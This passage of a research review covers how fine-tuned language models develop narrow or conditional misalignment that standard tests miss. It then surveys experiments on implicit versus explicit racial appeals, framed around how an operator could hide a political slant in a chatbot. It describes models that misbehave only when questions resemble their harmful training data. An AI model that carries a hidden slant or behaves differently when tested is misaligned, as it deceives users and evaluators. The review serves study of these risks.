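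This casts some doubt on how to interpret an encouraging result from Wang and colleagues, who suppressed a GPT-4o model's misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code. It is also a reason not to treat any of the percentages as a fixed property of a model or a subject, though it does not refute the persona account, because a model could switch easily between characters.

Whether a trained behaviour spreads also depends on the system prompt used in training. In one harmless case of spread, OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona, and the chatbot then mentioned goblins in unrelated conversations. Zhao and colleagues studied the question with 120 fine-tuned models, covering two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state. They defined the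 narrowness of a trained behaviour as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

Behaviours learned under unusual prompts spread less to other prompts. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and the narrowness of the behaviour was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. An intervention supports a causal link. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points when Zhao and colleagues trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt before teaching it flattery under the playful prompt. None of the four behaviours studied was political.

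A behaviour that appears only in certain contexts is easy to overlook. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts to make the bad behaviour look acceptable. All three reduced or eliminated misaligned answers on standard tests, but could leave behind a model that misbehaved when a question shared features with the harmful training data. In one series of GPT-4o models trained on mixed data, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but exceeded 20% on questions with such features.

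Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined one of the original controls, models trained on insecure code that users had asked for. These models had seemed safe in the first experiments, but GPT-4.1 trained this way showed significant misalignment when the test questions resembled the training prompts. An innocent reason for the insecure code therefore limits where the bad behaviour appears but does not always prevent it. The researchers suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", different characters for different contexts.

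Their experiments concern malicious behaviour, so we don't yet know whether political slants stay hidden in the same way. If they do, Graham and colleagues' result with neutral data should be re-examined, because a small average shift on ordinary questions cannot rule out a slant that returns in certain contexts. An operator could then test a model in good faith and still release it with a slant the tests missed.

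### Open prejudice, hidden prejudice and safety training

Developers train chatbots not to insult ethnic groups, but this training may reduce open prejudice more than hidden prejudice. The classic evidence is a 2024 study of dialect by Hofmann and colleagues. They used the matched guise, a method from linguistics in which judges assess speakers who differ only in dialect, so any difference in judgement must come from the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the results. The models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when the text mentioned them explicitly, but still made negative judgements when only features of African American English implied the speaker's race. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

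A likely reason is that a rater can recognise an insult in a single answer, but a bias against a dialect shows only when someone compares answers to two versions of the same text. Other stages of training may make the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that the models that score answers during training are on average 4 percentage points less accurate on African American English, and often score other varieties higher. Filters also remove the dialect disproportionately from pretraining data, where it makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major collections.

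GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, but studies from 2026 still find the hidden bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested housing-related judgements in four varieties of English: standard American, African American, standard Nigerian and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias related to both the speaker's racial identity and the prestige of the variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) studied open and commercial models and found more bias when a model compares texts directly. Direct comparison makes the difference in dialect more obvious, so the models' restraint apparently depends more on whether race is explicitly mentioned than on how visible the cue is. That study measured stereotypes, and the effect on real decisions remains untested.

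This evidence does not isolate safety training as the cause, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though of a different behaviour. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o with and without OpenAI's safety training on bad advice, and both became misaligned to a similar degree. When they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. Safety training therefore gives some protection against a harmful change of persona, depending on the later training method.

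Dialect bias is also an accident that affects how a model judges people, whereas a covert slant is a deliberate tilt in what it tells them. But the two are alike in what the training suppresses. ChatGPT's usual tone removed most of the right-economics model's extreme remarks and left most of its slant.

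## Implicit and explicit appeals: the theory and its tests

An operator that removes the slurs from a chatbot's answers but keeps the slant gains an advantage only if people react differently to the two versions. American political scientists have long studied this difference in election campaigns. Much of this research tests or disputes a theory that Mendelberg set out in *The Race Card* (2001). The theory concerns white politicians' appeals to white voters' feelings about Black Americans.

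### How the theory works

Mendelberg argues that many, arguably most, white Americans hold two conflicting attitudes. They resent Black Americans' claims on public resources and believe stereotypes about work, violence and sexuality. They also accept the norm of equality, the shared belief that openly endorsing racial inequality is unacceptable. Mendelberg thinks this acceptance is mostly sincere. People follow norms both to avoid criticism and to think well of themselves, so the norm can influence even decisions they make in private.

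An implicit appeal brings the resentment to mind without alerting people to the norm. A politician talks about crime or welfare, and a picture or a phrase adds the racial meaning. Voters take in the racial cue but don't recognise the message as racial, so they have no reason to question their reaction. An explicit appeal expresses the same content in racial words. Voters recognise that it breaks the norm, reject it, and take more care to keep race out of their judgement. An opponent can therefore stop an implicit appeal from working by pointing out its racial meaning, which makes it explicit.

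Under the theory, whether implicit or explicit racial appeals work better depends on the prevailing norm. In the early twentieth century, white voters expected candidates to show that they were committed to racial inequality, and a subtle message would have failed to do so. The civil rights movement, court rulings and new laws changed what voters would accept, and politicians changed their language to match. By the same logic, explicit appeals should start to work again if the norm of racial equality weakens.

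Mendelberg classifies appeals by their content, regardless of the politician's intent. In her scheme, only words can make an appeal explicit, so even a crude picture counts as implicit. She admits that this makes the classification imperfect. She also considers pictures more effective than words, because few phrases have a clear racial association and still sound neutral. Chatbots answer mostly in text, so experiments with coded words are a better guide to their effects than experiments with television images.

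### The Willie Horton case

Mendelberg's main example is the 1988 presidential election between George Bush and Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence there for murder, had escaped while on a weekend pass. He attacked a white couple in their home and raped the woman. Bush told the story repeatedly and blamed Dukakis. His official campaign never mentioned Horton's race, but news programmes and unofficial pro-Bush groups showed Horton's police photograph.

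According to Mendelberg, nobody publicly called the message racial for 19 of the campaign's 22 weeks, until the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson did on 21 October. Bush had risen in the polls after he first mentioned Horton in June and had pulled clearly ahead in October. His ratings fell soon after Jackson's accusation, but he still won the election.

This sequence fits the theory, but a falling poll lead has many possible causes. Mendelberg also analysed interviews with 900 white voters from a national survey, using the date of each interview to estimate what the person had seen. Racial attitudes affected ratings of the candidates least in the last phase of the campaign, after Jackson had spoken. Tokeshi and Mendelberg (2015), in *Countering Implicit Appeals*, later pointed out that news reports began to mention Horton's race at about the same time, and that this change, rather than the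 accusation of racism, may have weakened the message.

It is also unclear how much the public heard about race in those last weeks. In *Executing Hortons*, Mendelberg (1997) described the dispute over the advertisement as brief and mostly about things other than race. But in her 2001 book, which includes a detailed study of the news coverage, she wrote that race pervaded it from the moment Jackson spoke.

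Some commentators thought the Horton story had worked because voters were worried about crime. To test this, Mendelberg showed 77 white students at the University of Michigan either a real news report about Horton or one about pollution in Boston Harbor. She had chosen students who scored in the top and bottom tenths of their class on an earlier measure of prejudice. Because the class was liberal, even the more prejudiced group was only about average for the country. Mendelberg's later review of the evidence, *Racial Priming Revived* (2008), counts this experiment among those in which a racial message primed prejudice more than a nonracial one did.

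### Priming, persuasion and disapproval

Racial priming is a message's effect of making existing racial attitudes count for more in a political judgement. It doesn't require anyone to become more hostile. Suppose researchers measure opposition to welfare spending, Y, from 0 to 100, and racial resentment, R, from 0 to 1. Racial resentment is a survey score for moral disapproval of Black Americans' behaviour and demands. M is 1 for people who saw a message and 0 for people who did not. The researchers can then estimate

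Y = a + bR + cM + d(R × M)

Here b is the strength of the link between resentment and opposition when there is no message, and d is what the message adds to it. If resentment normally increases opposition, a positive d means the message primed resentment.

For example, take the invented values a = 40, b = 10, c = −15 and d = 30. Without the message, opposition is 40 among the least resentful people and 50 among the most resentful. With the message, it is 25 and 65, so the gap grows from 10 points to 40. A person in the middle of the resentment scale scores 45 either way. If the average person is in the middle, the message has primed resentment strongly without changing average opinion.

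Priming therefore differs from persuasion, which is a change in support for a policy or candidate. Both differ from disapproval, which is a judgement of the message. A voter can call an advertisement disgraceful and still be influenced by it. Mendelberg's theory predicts that explicit appeals prime and persuade less than implicit ones and draw more disapproval. Evidence for one of these predictions isn't evidence for the others.

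### Experiments that support the theory

In 1993, Mendelberg compared implicit and explicit appeals by showing 251 randomly chosen white residents of two Michigan cities, in their homes, television news about a campaign message against welfare. The implicit version showed Black welfare recipients without mentioning race, the explicit version added racial words, and a third version showed white recipients. Racial resentment influenced political opinions most strongly after residents watched the implicit version.

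Mendelberg had also planned a control group but had to leave it out because random assignment to it failed. Without it, the experiment can show that the implicit message primed resentment more than the explicit one did, but not whether the explicit message primed resentment more than no message.

In 1995 Mendelberg ran a similar experiment with 228 white residents of New Jersey. She also gave them false feedback about whether their views fell within the norm, to test whether norms influence how people respond to a message, as the theory requires. Resentment had a considerable effect on the choice of candidate when the candidate made a racial appeal, but a negligible effect otherwise. She concluded that the norm shapes people's decisions even when nobody else will learn of them.

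An experiment by Terkildsen (1993) is also evidence that norms matter. She showed 409 people from a Kentucky jury pool an article about a fictional candidate for governor, with a photograph altered to make him look white, light-skinned Black or dark-skinned Black. Among people who cared about how they appeared to others, prejudice affected ratings of the light-skinned candidate but not the dark-skinned one. These people seem to have controlled their prejudice when the candidate's race was most obvious. Among people who cared less about how they appeared, prejudice had more effect on ratings of the dark-skinned candidate.

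The largest priming effect in Mendelberg's review comes from Valentino, Hutchings and White (2002). During the 2000 election, they showed adults in Michigan a fictitious 30-second advertisement in which George W. Bush promised to cut wasteful government spending. The sample had 346 people, 293 of them white. The words stayed the same, but the pictures differed:

| Version | Pictures |
|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Nothing related to race |
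| **Race comparison** | Black people with the negative statements, white people with the positive ones |
| **Undeserving Black people** | Black people with the negative statements, no white people |
| **Deserving Black people** | The racial pairing reversed, with Black people shown favourably |
| **Undeserving white people** | The racial pairing reversed, with white people shown unfavourably |

In a control group that saw no Bush advertisement, racial resentment had no significant effect on the choice of candidate. After the version that portrayed Black people as undeserving, its effect was 62 points, presumably the difference between the least and most resentful viewers. That version also made people respond faster to words such as "black", a sign that race was on their minds. The version that portrayed Black people as deserving removed the effect of resentment, but the one that portrayed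 white people as undeserving did not. A survey experiment with 314 people in the Detroit area found a similar pattern.

The experiment is strong evidence that an implicit appeal can prime resentment. It can't show that an explicit appeal would have done worse, because none of the versions was explicit.

### Coded words without pictures

Hurwitz and Peffley (2005) asked 290 white Americans by telephone whether the government should spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on programmes against poverty. For half of them, the question described the criminals as "inner-city". Racial attitudes influenced the answers only when the question included that phrase, and then had more influence than fear of crime, party or ideology. A chatbot could use the phrase just as easily, as in the example about rent in the first section.

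In *When Race Matters and When It Doesn't*, White (2007) compared coded words with open references to race. In one experiment, 181 white and 160 Black adults read a newspaper article about a politician who wanted more money for food stamps. Depending on the version, the article described the people who would benefit as "inner city" families, as Black and Hispanic, as poor, or as working Americans. Racial attitudes influenced white readers' opinions only after the "inner city" version. Black readers responded more to the open reference, which appealed to solidarity with their group.

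The result for white readers fits Mendelberg's theory, but the explicit article argued for helping Black and Hispanic families, so it was not the openly hostile kind of explicit appeal. The experiment shows that naming a group can prime readers less than hinting at it, but not how white readers would have reacted to an insult.

### The largest test found no difference

In *The “Race Card” Revisited*, Huber and Lapinski (2006) tested the theory in two randomised experiments with over 6,300 people. The participants belonged to a national survey panel and watched advertisements at home through an internet device connected to their televisions.

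In the first experiment, participants saw an implicit advertisement against welfare, an explicit one, or one on an unrelated subject. Both welfare advertisements showed a Black woman. The explicit one added that too many recipients, "especially blacks", took advantage of taxpayers' money. In the second experiment, one group saw a white woman instead, and another saw the white woman and heard the explicit words about Black people.

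Huber and Lapinski asked participants afterwards whether it was good for democracy that groups ran such advertisements. As the theory predicted, people who had seen the explicit version disapproved more, by 7 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 6 in the second. Contrary to the theory, however, the implicit version primed racial resentment no more than the explicit one did.

They suggested that Mendelberg's samples were too small, too local and too well educated to show how the country would react. In their own data, both kinds of message seemed to activate resentment slightly among less educated people, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. The Society Pages, a sociology website, quotes their conclusion that explicit appeals don't provoke an egalitarian reaction among these voters. If they are right, the norm leads only part of the public to reject explicit appeals.

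### Mendelberg's objections

Mendelberg replied that Huber and Lapinski's experiments could not have detected the effect. One of her three main objections was that the difference in disapproval between the two advertisements was suspiciously small. If people had recognised the explicit advertisement as racist, she argued, they should have judged it much more harshly than the implicit one. The question was also vague, since a person who dislikes all political advertising would give the same answer about both versions. But a weak reaction could also mean that people objected less to explicit appeals than the theory assumes.

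Her objection to the order of the questions is stronger. Huber and Lapinski measured racial attitudes just before showing the advertisements. Those questions may have primed everyone, including the control group, and left little for the advertisements to add. Huber and Lapinski accepted this risk because seeing an advertisement first might change the answers. Their concern was reasonable, since one experiment in Mendelberg's review found that crime news with Black suspects raised negative stereotypes by 6 points among some white viewers.

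Mendelberg's solution is to measure attitudes well before the experiment, as she did with the Michigan students. It was still uncertain how much the order matters when Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026) designed a direct test, reported in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*. They compared people who answered no racial questions beforehand with people who answered one of three sets of them.

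Mendelberg also doubted that most participants had seen the advertisements. In an earlier study that used the same technology, technical problems kept at least 62% of first-wave participants from receiving any advertisement. Her doubt depends on the assumption that the failure rate was similar here.

Even if she is right, failed delivery can't explain everything. If only 38% of people had seen their advertisement, an effect of 62 points, like the one Valentino and colleagues found, would have shrunk to about 24 points, which a study with thousands of participants should have detected. Failed delivery could have hidden a small effect, and more easily in combination with the order of the questions.

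### What survives the exchange

Huber and Lapinski (2008), in *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication*, called these concerns unfounded and argued that the studies supporting the theory had serious flaws of their own. Mendelberg answered again in *Racial Priming* (2008), writing that both sides agreed that racial attitudes shape opinions on policy and that implicit messages can prime those attitudes. They still disagreed about the effect of explicit messages.

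There is good evidence that implicit appeals can prime racial attitudes. Mendelberg's review lists 17 studies with different samples, issues and cues. Four are her own, including the Horton survey, which wasn't an experiment. The other 13 make it unlikely that the effect depends on one researcher's methods. Huber and Lapinski's result is a reason to doubt that the effect is always large.

There is much less evidence that implicit appeals prime more than explicit ones, because most of the 17 studies compared a racial cue with no cue or with a favourable one. The most direct evidence comes from Mendelberg's Michigan and New Jersey experiments and White's two experiments. In 2008 Mendelberg conceded that her original conclusion about explicit messages might be "too unqualified". She suggested that such messages might work on some groups, such as white men in the South, or when they concern a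 policy dispute and don't insult anyone. She also proposed treating implicit and explicit as two ends of a scale. In later experiments, including those in *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019), the theory failed for appeals against Black Americans.

An operator can therefore expect coded language to work on some people, but this research doesn't establish that open hostility would work less well. It also doesn't show that a coded left-wing slant would have the same effect. The theory relies on a norm against anti-Black racism, and Mendelberg deliberately left aside implicit appeals in favour of Black Americans. Contempt for white rural Christians might violate a different norm, or the same readers might not see it as prejudice.

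### Looking for the mechanism in the brain

Researchers who run priming experiments infer what happens in people's minds from their opinions. In *The Neural Mechanisms of Race Priming in American Politics*, Gonzalez and Haas tried to observe the process more directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They recruited 27 white adults, but a technical fault left only 25 with usable answers.

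The participants rated their support for giving government aid to 160 applicants, based on descriptions that were irrelevant to the decision, such as that an applicant hummed while eating. A Black or white man's face appeared before each description, either for a full second or for 30 milliseconds between patterns of random dots, which was too brief for participants to notice.

Participants slightly favoured Black applicants when they could see the faces and favoured neither group when the faces were hidden. The theory predicts a bias against Black applicants in the hidden condition. The difference between the two conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063).

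The scans partly supported the theory. Regions associated with noticing a conflict and controlling a response were more active when the faces were visible. Two regions associated with conflict and emotion, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, were also more active in people whose judgements became more favourable to Black applicants in that condition. But the amygdala, which is associated with automatic emotional reactions, was not more active when the faces were hidden.

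The experiment doesn't reproduce the difference between implicit and explicit appeals very well. Viewers of the Horton coverage could see his face clearly but, according to the theory, didn't recognise the message as racial. Mendelberg defines a visible Black face without racial words as an implicit cue, yet Gonzalez and Haas used it as the explicit condition. Their main comparison also combined Black and white faces, so some of the extra activity may have come from seeing a person instead of dots. The results suggest that people exercise more control when they are aware of race, but don't show how a coded message avoids that control.

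### Does pointing out the code disarm it?

If Mendelberg's theory is right, a critic could weaken a coded message just by explaining it. Tokeshi and Mendelberg tested this in 2013 with 766 white Americans, most of them recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. They read about an advertisement that attacked a fictitious Senate candidate for pardoning a criminal. The researchers varied whether the candidate and the criminal were Black or white, and used digitally blended faces to keep other facial features similar.

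Combined with an earlier experiment on 670 people, the results first show how priming can occur without persuasion. Take a white candidate, and let R again be racial resentment from 0 to 1. Making the criminal Black instead of white changed the candidate's rating relative to the attacker by about

0.25 − 0.38R

on a scale from −1 to 1. The change became more negative as resentment rose, so the Black criminal's picture primed resentment. But it hurt the candidate only when R was above about 0.66, and roughly two thirds of the participants scored lower than that. For most people in this sample, the attack with a racial cue was less damaging than the same attack without one. Tokeshi and Mendelberg measured resentment at the end of the experiment, so what participants had read may have influenced it.

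In the 2013 experiment, participants then read either one of several replies from the attacked candidate or an unrelated article. The table shows which replies clearly improved the candidate's rating relative to the attacker's.

| Reply | White candidate, Black criminal | Black candidate, Black criminal | Black candidate, white criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calls the attack racial** | Yes | No | No |
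| **Calls it divisive, without mentioning race** | No | No | No |
| **Explains the pardon** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Explains the pardon and calls the attack racial** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Changes the subject to the economy** | Yes | No | No |
| **No reply** | No | No | No |

Calling the attack racial helped only the white candidate, and it did not clearly help him in the earlier experiment, which had less realistic faces and no party labels. Explaining the pardon worked more consistently. The candidate said that the trial judge had recommended it and that a bipartisan parole board had voted for it unanimously.

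These results give the theory limited support. A reply about the economy also helped the white candidate, even though it did not reveal the attack's racial meaning. The replies may have worked for other reasons, such as making the candidate look confident. Tokeshi and Mendelberg also measured whether the replies changed ratings of the candidates, not whether they weakened the influence of racial resentment, and a reply could win back support without undoing the priming.

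The effect of an accusation may also depend on who makes it. Tokeshi and Mendelberg cite an earlier finding that white Americans were more likely to see a police shooting as racist when a white politician called it racist than when a Black politician did. The accused can also respond by accusing the critic. When Barack Obama suggested in 2008 that an opponent's advertisement was meant to make voters afraid of his appearance, the opponent's campaign accused him of playing "the race card". An operator could respond to critics of its chatbot in a similar way. The experiments suggest that those critics would do better to supply the facts the chatbot left out than to rely on the accusation alone.

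## Whether audiences still reject explicit appeals

Mendelberg's theory implies that open racial appeals will work again if the norm of equality weakens. *When are Explicit Racial Appeals Accepted?* (Christiani, 2021) compares two campaigns that suggest the norm has weakened. In 2006 Senator George Allen of Virginia, the clear favourite for re-election, mocked a campaign volunteer of Indian descent with a racial slur. His support fell by 16 points and he lost. Ten years later Donald Trump called Mexicans rapists and criminals, never apologised, and won the presidency. The two elections differed in many other ways, so experiments are a better guide to what changed.

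### Coded and open messages with the same effect

Nicholas Valentino helped run the experiment on George W. Bush's advertisements that produced the largest priming effect in Mendelberg's review. Sixteen years later, *The changing norms of racial political rhetoric and the end of racial priming* (Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek, 2018) reported four experiments on nationally representative samples. Participants received an implicit racial message, an explicit one or none. According to Christiani, participants' racial attitudes predicted their opinions of Barack Obama, Sarah Palin and Obama's health insurance law whichever message they received.

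In the equation Y = a + bR + cM + d(R × M) from the previous section, this means that b was large and d was close to zero for both kinds of message. Neither kind made racial attitudes matter more than they already did. Open appeals had therefore not become more powerful, and coded appeals primed racial attitudes no better than open appeals or no message at all.

Participants recognised the racial content of the explicit messages, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Valentino and colleagues report that many people notice racial hostility but no longer feel angry or disturbed about it. In Huber and Lapinski's experiments, published in 2006, participants had still disapproved slightly more of the explicit advertisement.

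In *The Trump Effect*, Newman, Merolla and colleagues (2020) think this change happened because Obama's presidency made white Americans more anxious about race, which lowered the risk of using open appeals. Trump can't have caused it because, as they point out, the four experiments took place well before he ran for office. They also note that support for the norm of equality had not shifted, so people may still believe in equality while no longer punishing politicians who attack it.

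Part of the result may come from how researchers measure racial attitudes. Newman and colleagues avoided the common racial resentment scale because it may partly measure ordinary conservatism. A scale with that flaw would predict opinions of Obama's health law whatever message people had seen.

In October 2018, Anspach showed white Americans one of three real tweets by Trump (*Trumping the equality norm?*, 2020). One praised the economy, one complained about crime in inner cities, and one falsely claimed that Black people had killed 81% of white murder victims (the actual share was about 15%). Both the coded tweet about inner cities and the openly racial tweet about murder strengthened the link between racial resentment and describing Black Americans in starkly negative stereotypes. Neither changed which issues people thought important.

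Unlike the messages in the four national experiments, these tweets did have a priming effect. The difference may be that opinions of Obama already depended on racial attitudes as much as they could, while people's willingness to voice a stereotype could still increase. Anspach measured resentment just before showing the tweets, a practice Mendelberg had criticised in Huber and Lapinski's work. But this tends to hide priming, so it doesn't explain the effect he found. All three tweets came from Trump, however, and the same words from a chatbot might have less effect.

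### Which group the message attacks

In *No, You're Playing the Race Card*, Reny, Valenzuela and Collingwood compared coded and open appeals against Black Americans, immigrants and Latinos, before Trump's rise and after his 2016 victory. Mendelberg's theory always failed for appeals against Black Americans, sometimes failed for those against immigrants, and consistently held for those against Latinos.

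They give two reasons for the failures. Some white Americans tolerated the open version, which makes open hostility less risky for an operator. Others recognised the coded version as racial when it paired a group with an issue that politicians often link to it, such as Black Americans with welfare. Familiar code words of this kind no longer hide much, so an operator that relied on them could reveal its slant even to readers who didn't object to it.

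Research by Arora, which Christiani cites, complicates the ranking of groups because it found that people were less willing to accept open appeals against Black Americans than against other minorities. Both this finding and that of Reny and colleagues could be right, since Arora compared open messages about different groups, whereas Reny and colleagues compared open and coded messages about the same group. Together, the findings don't show which minority an audience will defend most readily.

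In their review chapter *Evolution of Experiments on Racial Priming*, Valenzuela and Reny (2021) conclude that existing models may no longer explain how racial messages work. They list as open questions whether coded messages still prime white Americans, who is most susceptible, and how researchers can write a message that counts as implicit. Gonzalez and Haas (2024) still describe the evidence as dependent on context in *The Neural Mechanisms of Race Priming in American Politics*.

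### Fear of losing status

Christiani tested whether white Americans accept open appeals more readily when they feel their group is losing its position. She measured the racial resentment of about 650 white people in late 2018 and ran the experiment early the next year, so that the questions about race could not influence it. Some participants read a news article saying that racial minorities might become the majority within a generation. Others read a false report that this was no longer likely, or an article about Americans moving house.

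Everyone then saw the same invented campaign flyer. It had a photograph of Black protesters beside a complaint about welfare and an explicit accusation that African Americans were taking handouts from taxpayers.

The article about a future minority majority had no significant effect on the average rating of the flyer. It did make some readers anxious, angry or worried. Christiani used a statistical model to estimate how much the article changed people's ratings by way of these feelings:

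| Rating of the flyer | Scale | Change through felt threat |
|---|---|---|
| **It makes a fair point** | 1–5 | +0.23 |
| **I would vote for the candidate** | 1–6 | +0.25 |
| **I agree with its claim about African Americans** | 1–7 | +0.20 |
| **It offends me** | 1–5 | 0.00 |
| **It is racially insensitive** | 1–5 | −0.08 (not significant) |

Christiani calls these effects fairly small. Threat made people agree with the flyer more without making them find it less offensive.

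The estimates are less secure than an ordinary experimental result. The model splits the article's total effect into two parts:

total effect = effect through felt threat + effect through everything else

If the total effect is near zero but the effect through threat is positive, either the article also made some people like the flyer less for another reason, which Christiani doesn't identify, or the model overstates the effect of threat. She assigned the articles at random, but not the feelings of threat, and people who worry about demographic change may like such flyers more anyway. She adjusted for party, ideology and racial resentment, which reduces this problem but cannot rule it out. The flyer itself also made people in every group anxious, which may have hidden some of the article's effect.

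Republicans who felt threatened became 0.35 points more willing to vote for the candidate, while Democrats showed no significant change on any rating. People with low racial resentment didn't change significantly either. Christiani suggests that Democrats may not find this kind of demographic change threatening, since minorities tend to vote for their party.

### When other politicians stay silent

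Newman and colleagues studied whether open hostility from a politician encourages prejudiced people to act on their views. In March and April 2016 they measured 1,287 Americans' stereotypes of Hispanics, then invited them back three days later. The 997 who returned read one of six articles about the presidential primaries.

Participants next judged a story about Darren, an office manager who dislikes an intern named Miguel and throws away his lunch because it is "greasy". Ninety-one percent of participants called this unacceptable. The table shows how much more likely highly prejudiced participants were than less prejudiced ones to choose two of the milder answers.

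| What the article covered | "Neither good nor bad" | "Completely acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| **Jeb Bush on campaign finance** | About 0 | About 0 |
| **Jeb Bush on immigration** | Not significant | Not significant |
| **Trump on campaign finance** | +10 points | +3 points |
| **Trump calling Mexican immigrants rapists** | +11 points | +4 points |
| **The same remarks, with both parties silent about them** | +25 points | +16 points |
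| **The same remarks, with leaders of both parties condemning them** | Similar to the remarks alone | Similar to the remarks alone |

After the neutral article about Bush, prejudiced participants judged Darren as harshly as everyone else did, so they seem to have known the norm and followed it. Their judgements differed most from other participants' after the article in which other politicians let Trump's remarks pass, and this was the only article whose effect clearly differed from that of the neutral one. The difference between this article and the one with Trump's remarks alone wasn't statistically significant, so it is plausible but unproven that the politicians' silence added to the effect.

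Participants also rated the survey's fictitious manager, Juan Ramirez. After the article about silence, highly prejudiced people were 67 percentage points less likely than less prejudiced ones to rate his work "very good". This gap was nearly 20 points wider than after Trump's remarks alone, but that difference wasn't significant either.

Condemnation by both parties had little effect on average. It seemed to work on people who adjust their behaviour to what others expect, since prejudice did not affect their judgement of Darren. But only about 166 people read each article, and the researchers split those readers further using single true-or-false personality questions, so the result needs to be replicated.

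The experiment measured tolerance of an insulting act, not support for Trump's remarks, and it had no coded message for comparison. It shows that an open appeal can encourage people who already hold a prejudice. The less prejudiced participants did not change, so the experiment provides no evidence that such an appeal creates prejudice in others. xAI apologised for Grok's posts in July 2025, so that incident can't show how people react when an institution stands by its extreme message.

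### What people said about themselves after 2016

Daniel Hopkins and Samantha Washington surveyed the same panel of Americans 13 times between 2008 and 2018. According to their abstract, reproduced in *With the rise of Trump, the fall of racial prejudice?* (Bownds, 2019), white Americans expressed less prejudice against Black and Hispanic people after the 2016 election on most measures, and the researchers could rule out even a small average increase. This is evidence against the idea that Trump's open rhetoric destroyed the norm, because Americans should then have become more willing to express prejudice in surveys.

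They suggest that prejudice can behave "thermostatically", moving against the direction in which a president pushes. The decline in white prejudice was strongest among Democrats, according to Penn Today's *Despite Trump's racial rhetoric, white prejudice has gone down, Penn study finds*, though The Democratic Strategist (2020) quotes a summary in which prejudice also fell among white Republicans.

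The panel is unusually good evidence because it tracked the same people over time. Its original recruiters found them through postal addresses and random telephone numbers rather than accepting volunteers from the internet. In *Stable Views in a Time of Tumult*, Hopkins acknowledges that the panel's members were more politically engaged than the public and that none was younger than 30 by 2020. He also points out that an average can hide a minority moving the other way. Penn Today quotes him as saying that Trump may have "galvanized a small number of highly prejudiced white Americans" while millions of others distanced themselves from prejudice.

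Other researchers found such a split in *Changes in Americans' prejudices during the presidency of Donald Trump* (2022), which combined 13 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Explicit racial and religious prejudice rose among Trump's supporters and fell among his opponents, and changing social norms appeared to explain both changes. The two research teams agree about Trump's opponents but not entirely about his supporters, perhaps because Republicans and Trump supporters aren't quite the same people and the teams asked different questions.

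None of this contradicts Valentino and colleagues, who examined how people respond to a politician's message. Hopkins and Washington asked people about their own attitudes. A voter can become less prejudiced and still not punish a candidate for saying something racist.

Around the 2016 election, the psychologist Christian Crandall and his colleagues measured how acceptable people thought prejudice was and how prejudiced they said they were themselves. According to Pacific Standard's *Trump's Election Made Bigotry More Acceptable*, supporters of both candidates thought afterwards that prejudice had become more acceptable, but only against the groups Trump had targeted. Yet people reported being less prejudiced against those groups than before. Crandall's team thought this was because people judge their own prejudice by comparison with others, so they felt more tolerant when the country seemed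 more prejudiced.

### The 2024 election

Crandall's team repeated the study in 2024 and published the results in January 2026 as *Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*. The researchers asked 362 students about prejudice against 128 groups before the election and asked 261 different students afterwards. Another 188 people rated how negatively Trump had spoken about each group. The researchers then compared groups that had faced similar levels of prejudice before the election, to see whether prejudice rose more against those he had attacked.

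After Trump's 2024 win, students thought that prejudice against these groups had become more acceptable, as they had in 2016, but this time they also reported more prejudice of their own. Dolan (2026), in *Donald Trump's 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice*, reports that the pattern was equally strong whichever party students leaned towards. Crandall suggests that Trump's 2016 win surprised people and so changed their standard of comparison, while his 2024 win surprised them less.

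The 2024 study therefore points the opposite way from Hopkins and Washington's panel, but it is weaker evidence about the public. The students came from a single Midwestern university, and most were white women. Arnold and colleagues found that overall levels of prejudice stayed mostly stable, and Crandall calls the effects "not large". The study had no comparison group that was unexposed to the election, so other events that autumn may have contributed to the effects. The increase in perceived acceptability is the more reliable finding, because the researchers have observed it after two elections.

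### Who still punishes open hostility

White Americans with liberal views on race still react against an appeal once they see it as racial. Christiani describes an experiment by Banks and Hicks (2019) in which pointing out the racial content of a coded message made white racial liberals withdraw their support, while white racial conservatives kept supporting it.

One explanation is that conservatives no longer share the norm of equality. *The "Racist Card"*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, proposes instead that Republican leaders may have taught their voters to distrust people who make accusations of racism, without attacking the idea of equality itself. Voters could then sincerely oppose racism and still dismiss each accusation as a political trick. The conference abstract reports no results, so this remains a hypothesis.

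Liberals' reactions also depend on the reason a speaker gives. Moon, Barlev and Neuberg, in *Justifying Antisemitism*, ran three experiments with 979 Americans in late 2024. Participants read about people who disliked a minority and rated how much they liked each person, from 1 to 7. When the person gave no reason, liberals disliked them more than conservatives did, whichever minority was the target. In one experiment, some of the prejudiced people justified their dislike by citing human rights violations by a foreign country linked to the group, such as Israel's treatment of Palestinians. The table shows how this reason changed participants' ratings.

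| Group the person disliked | Change among liberals | Change among conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Jewish Americans** | +0.78 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| **Black Americans** | +0.56 | −0.38 (not significant) |
| **Muslim Americans** | +0.80 | +0.62 |
| **Chinese Americans** | +0.88 | +0.63 |
| **Russian Americans** | +0.93 | −0.52 (not significant) |

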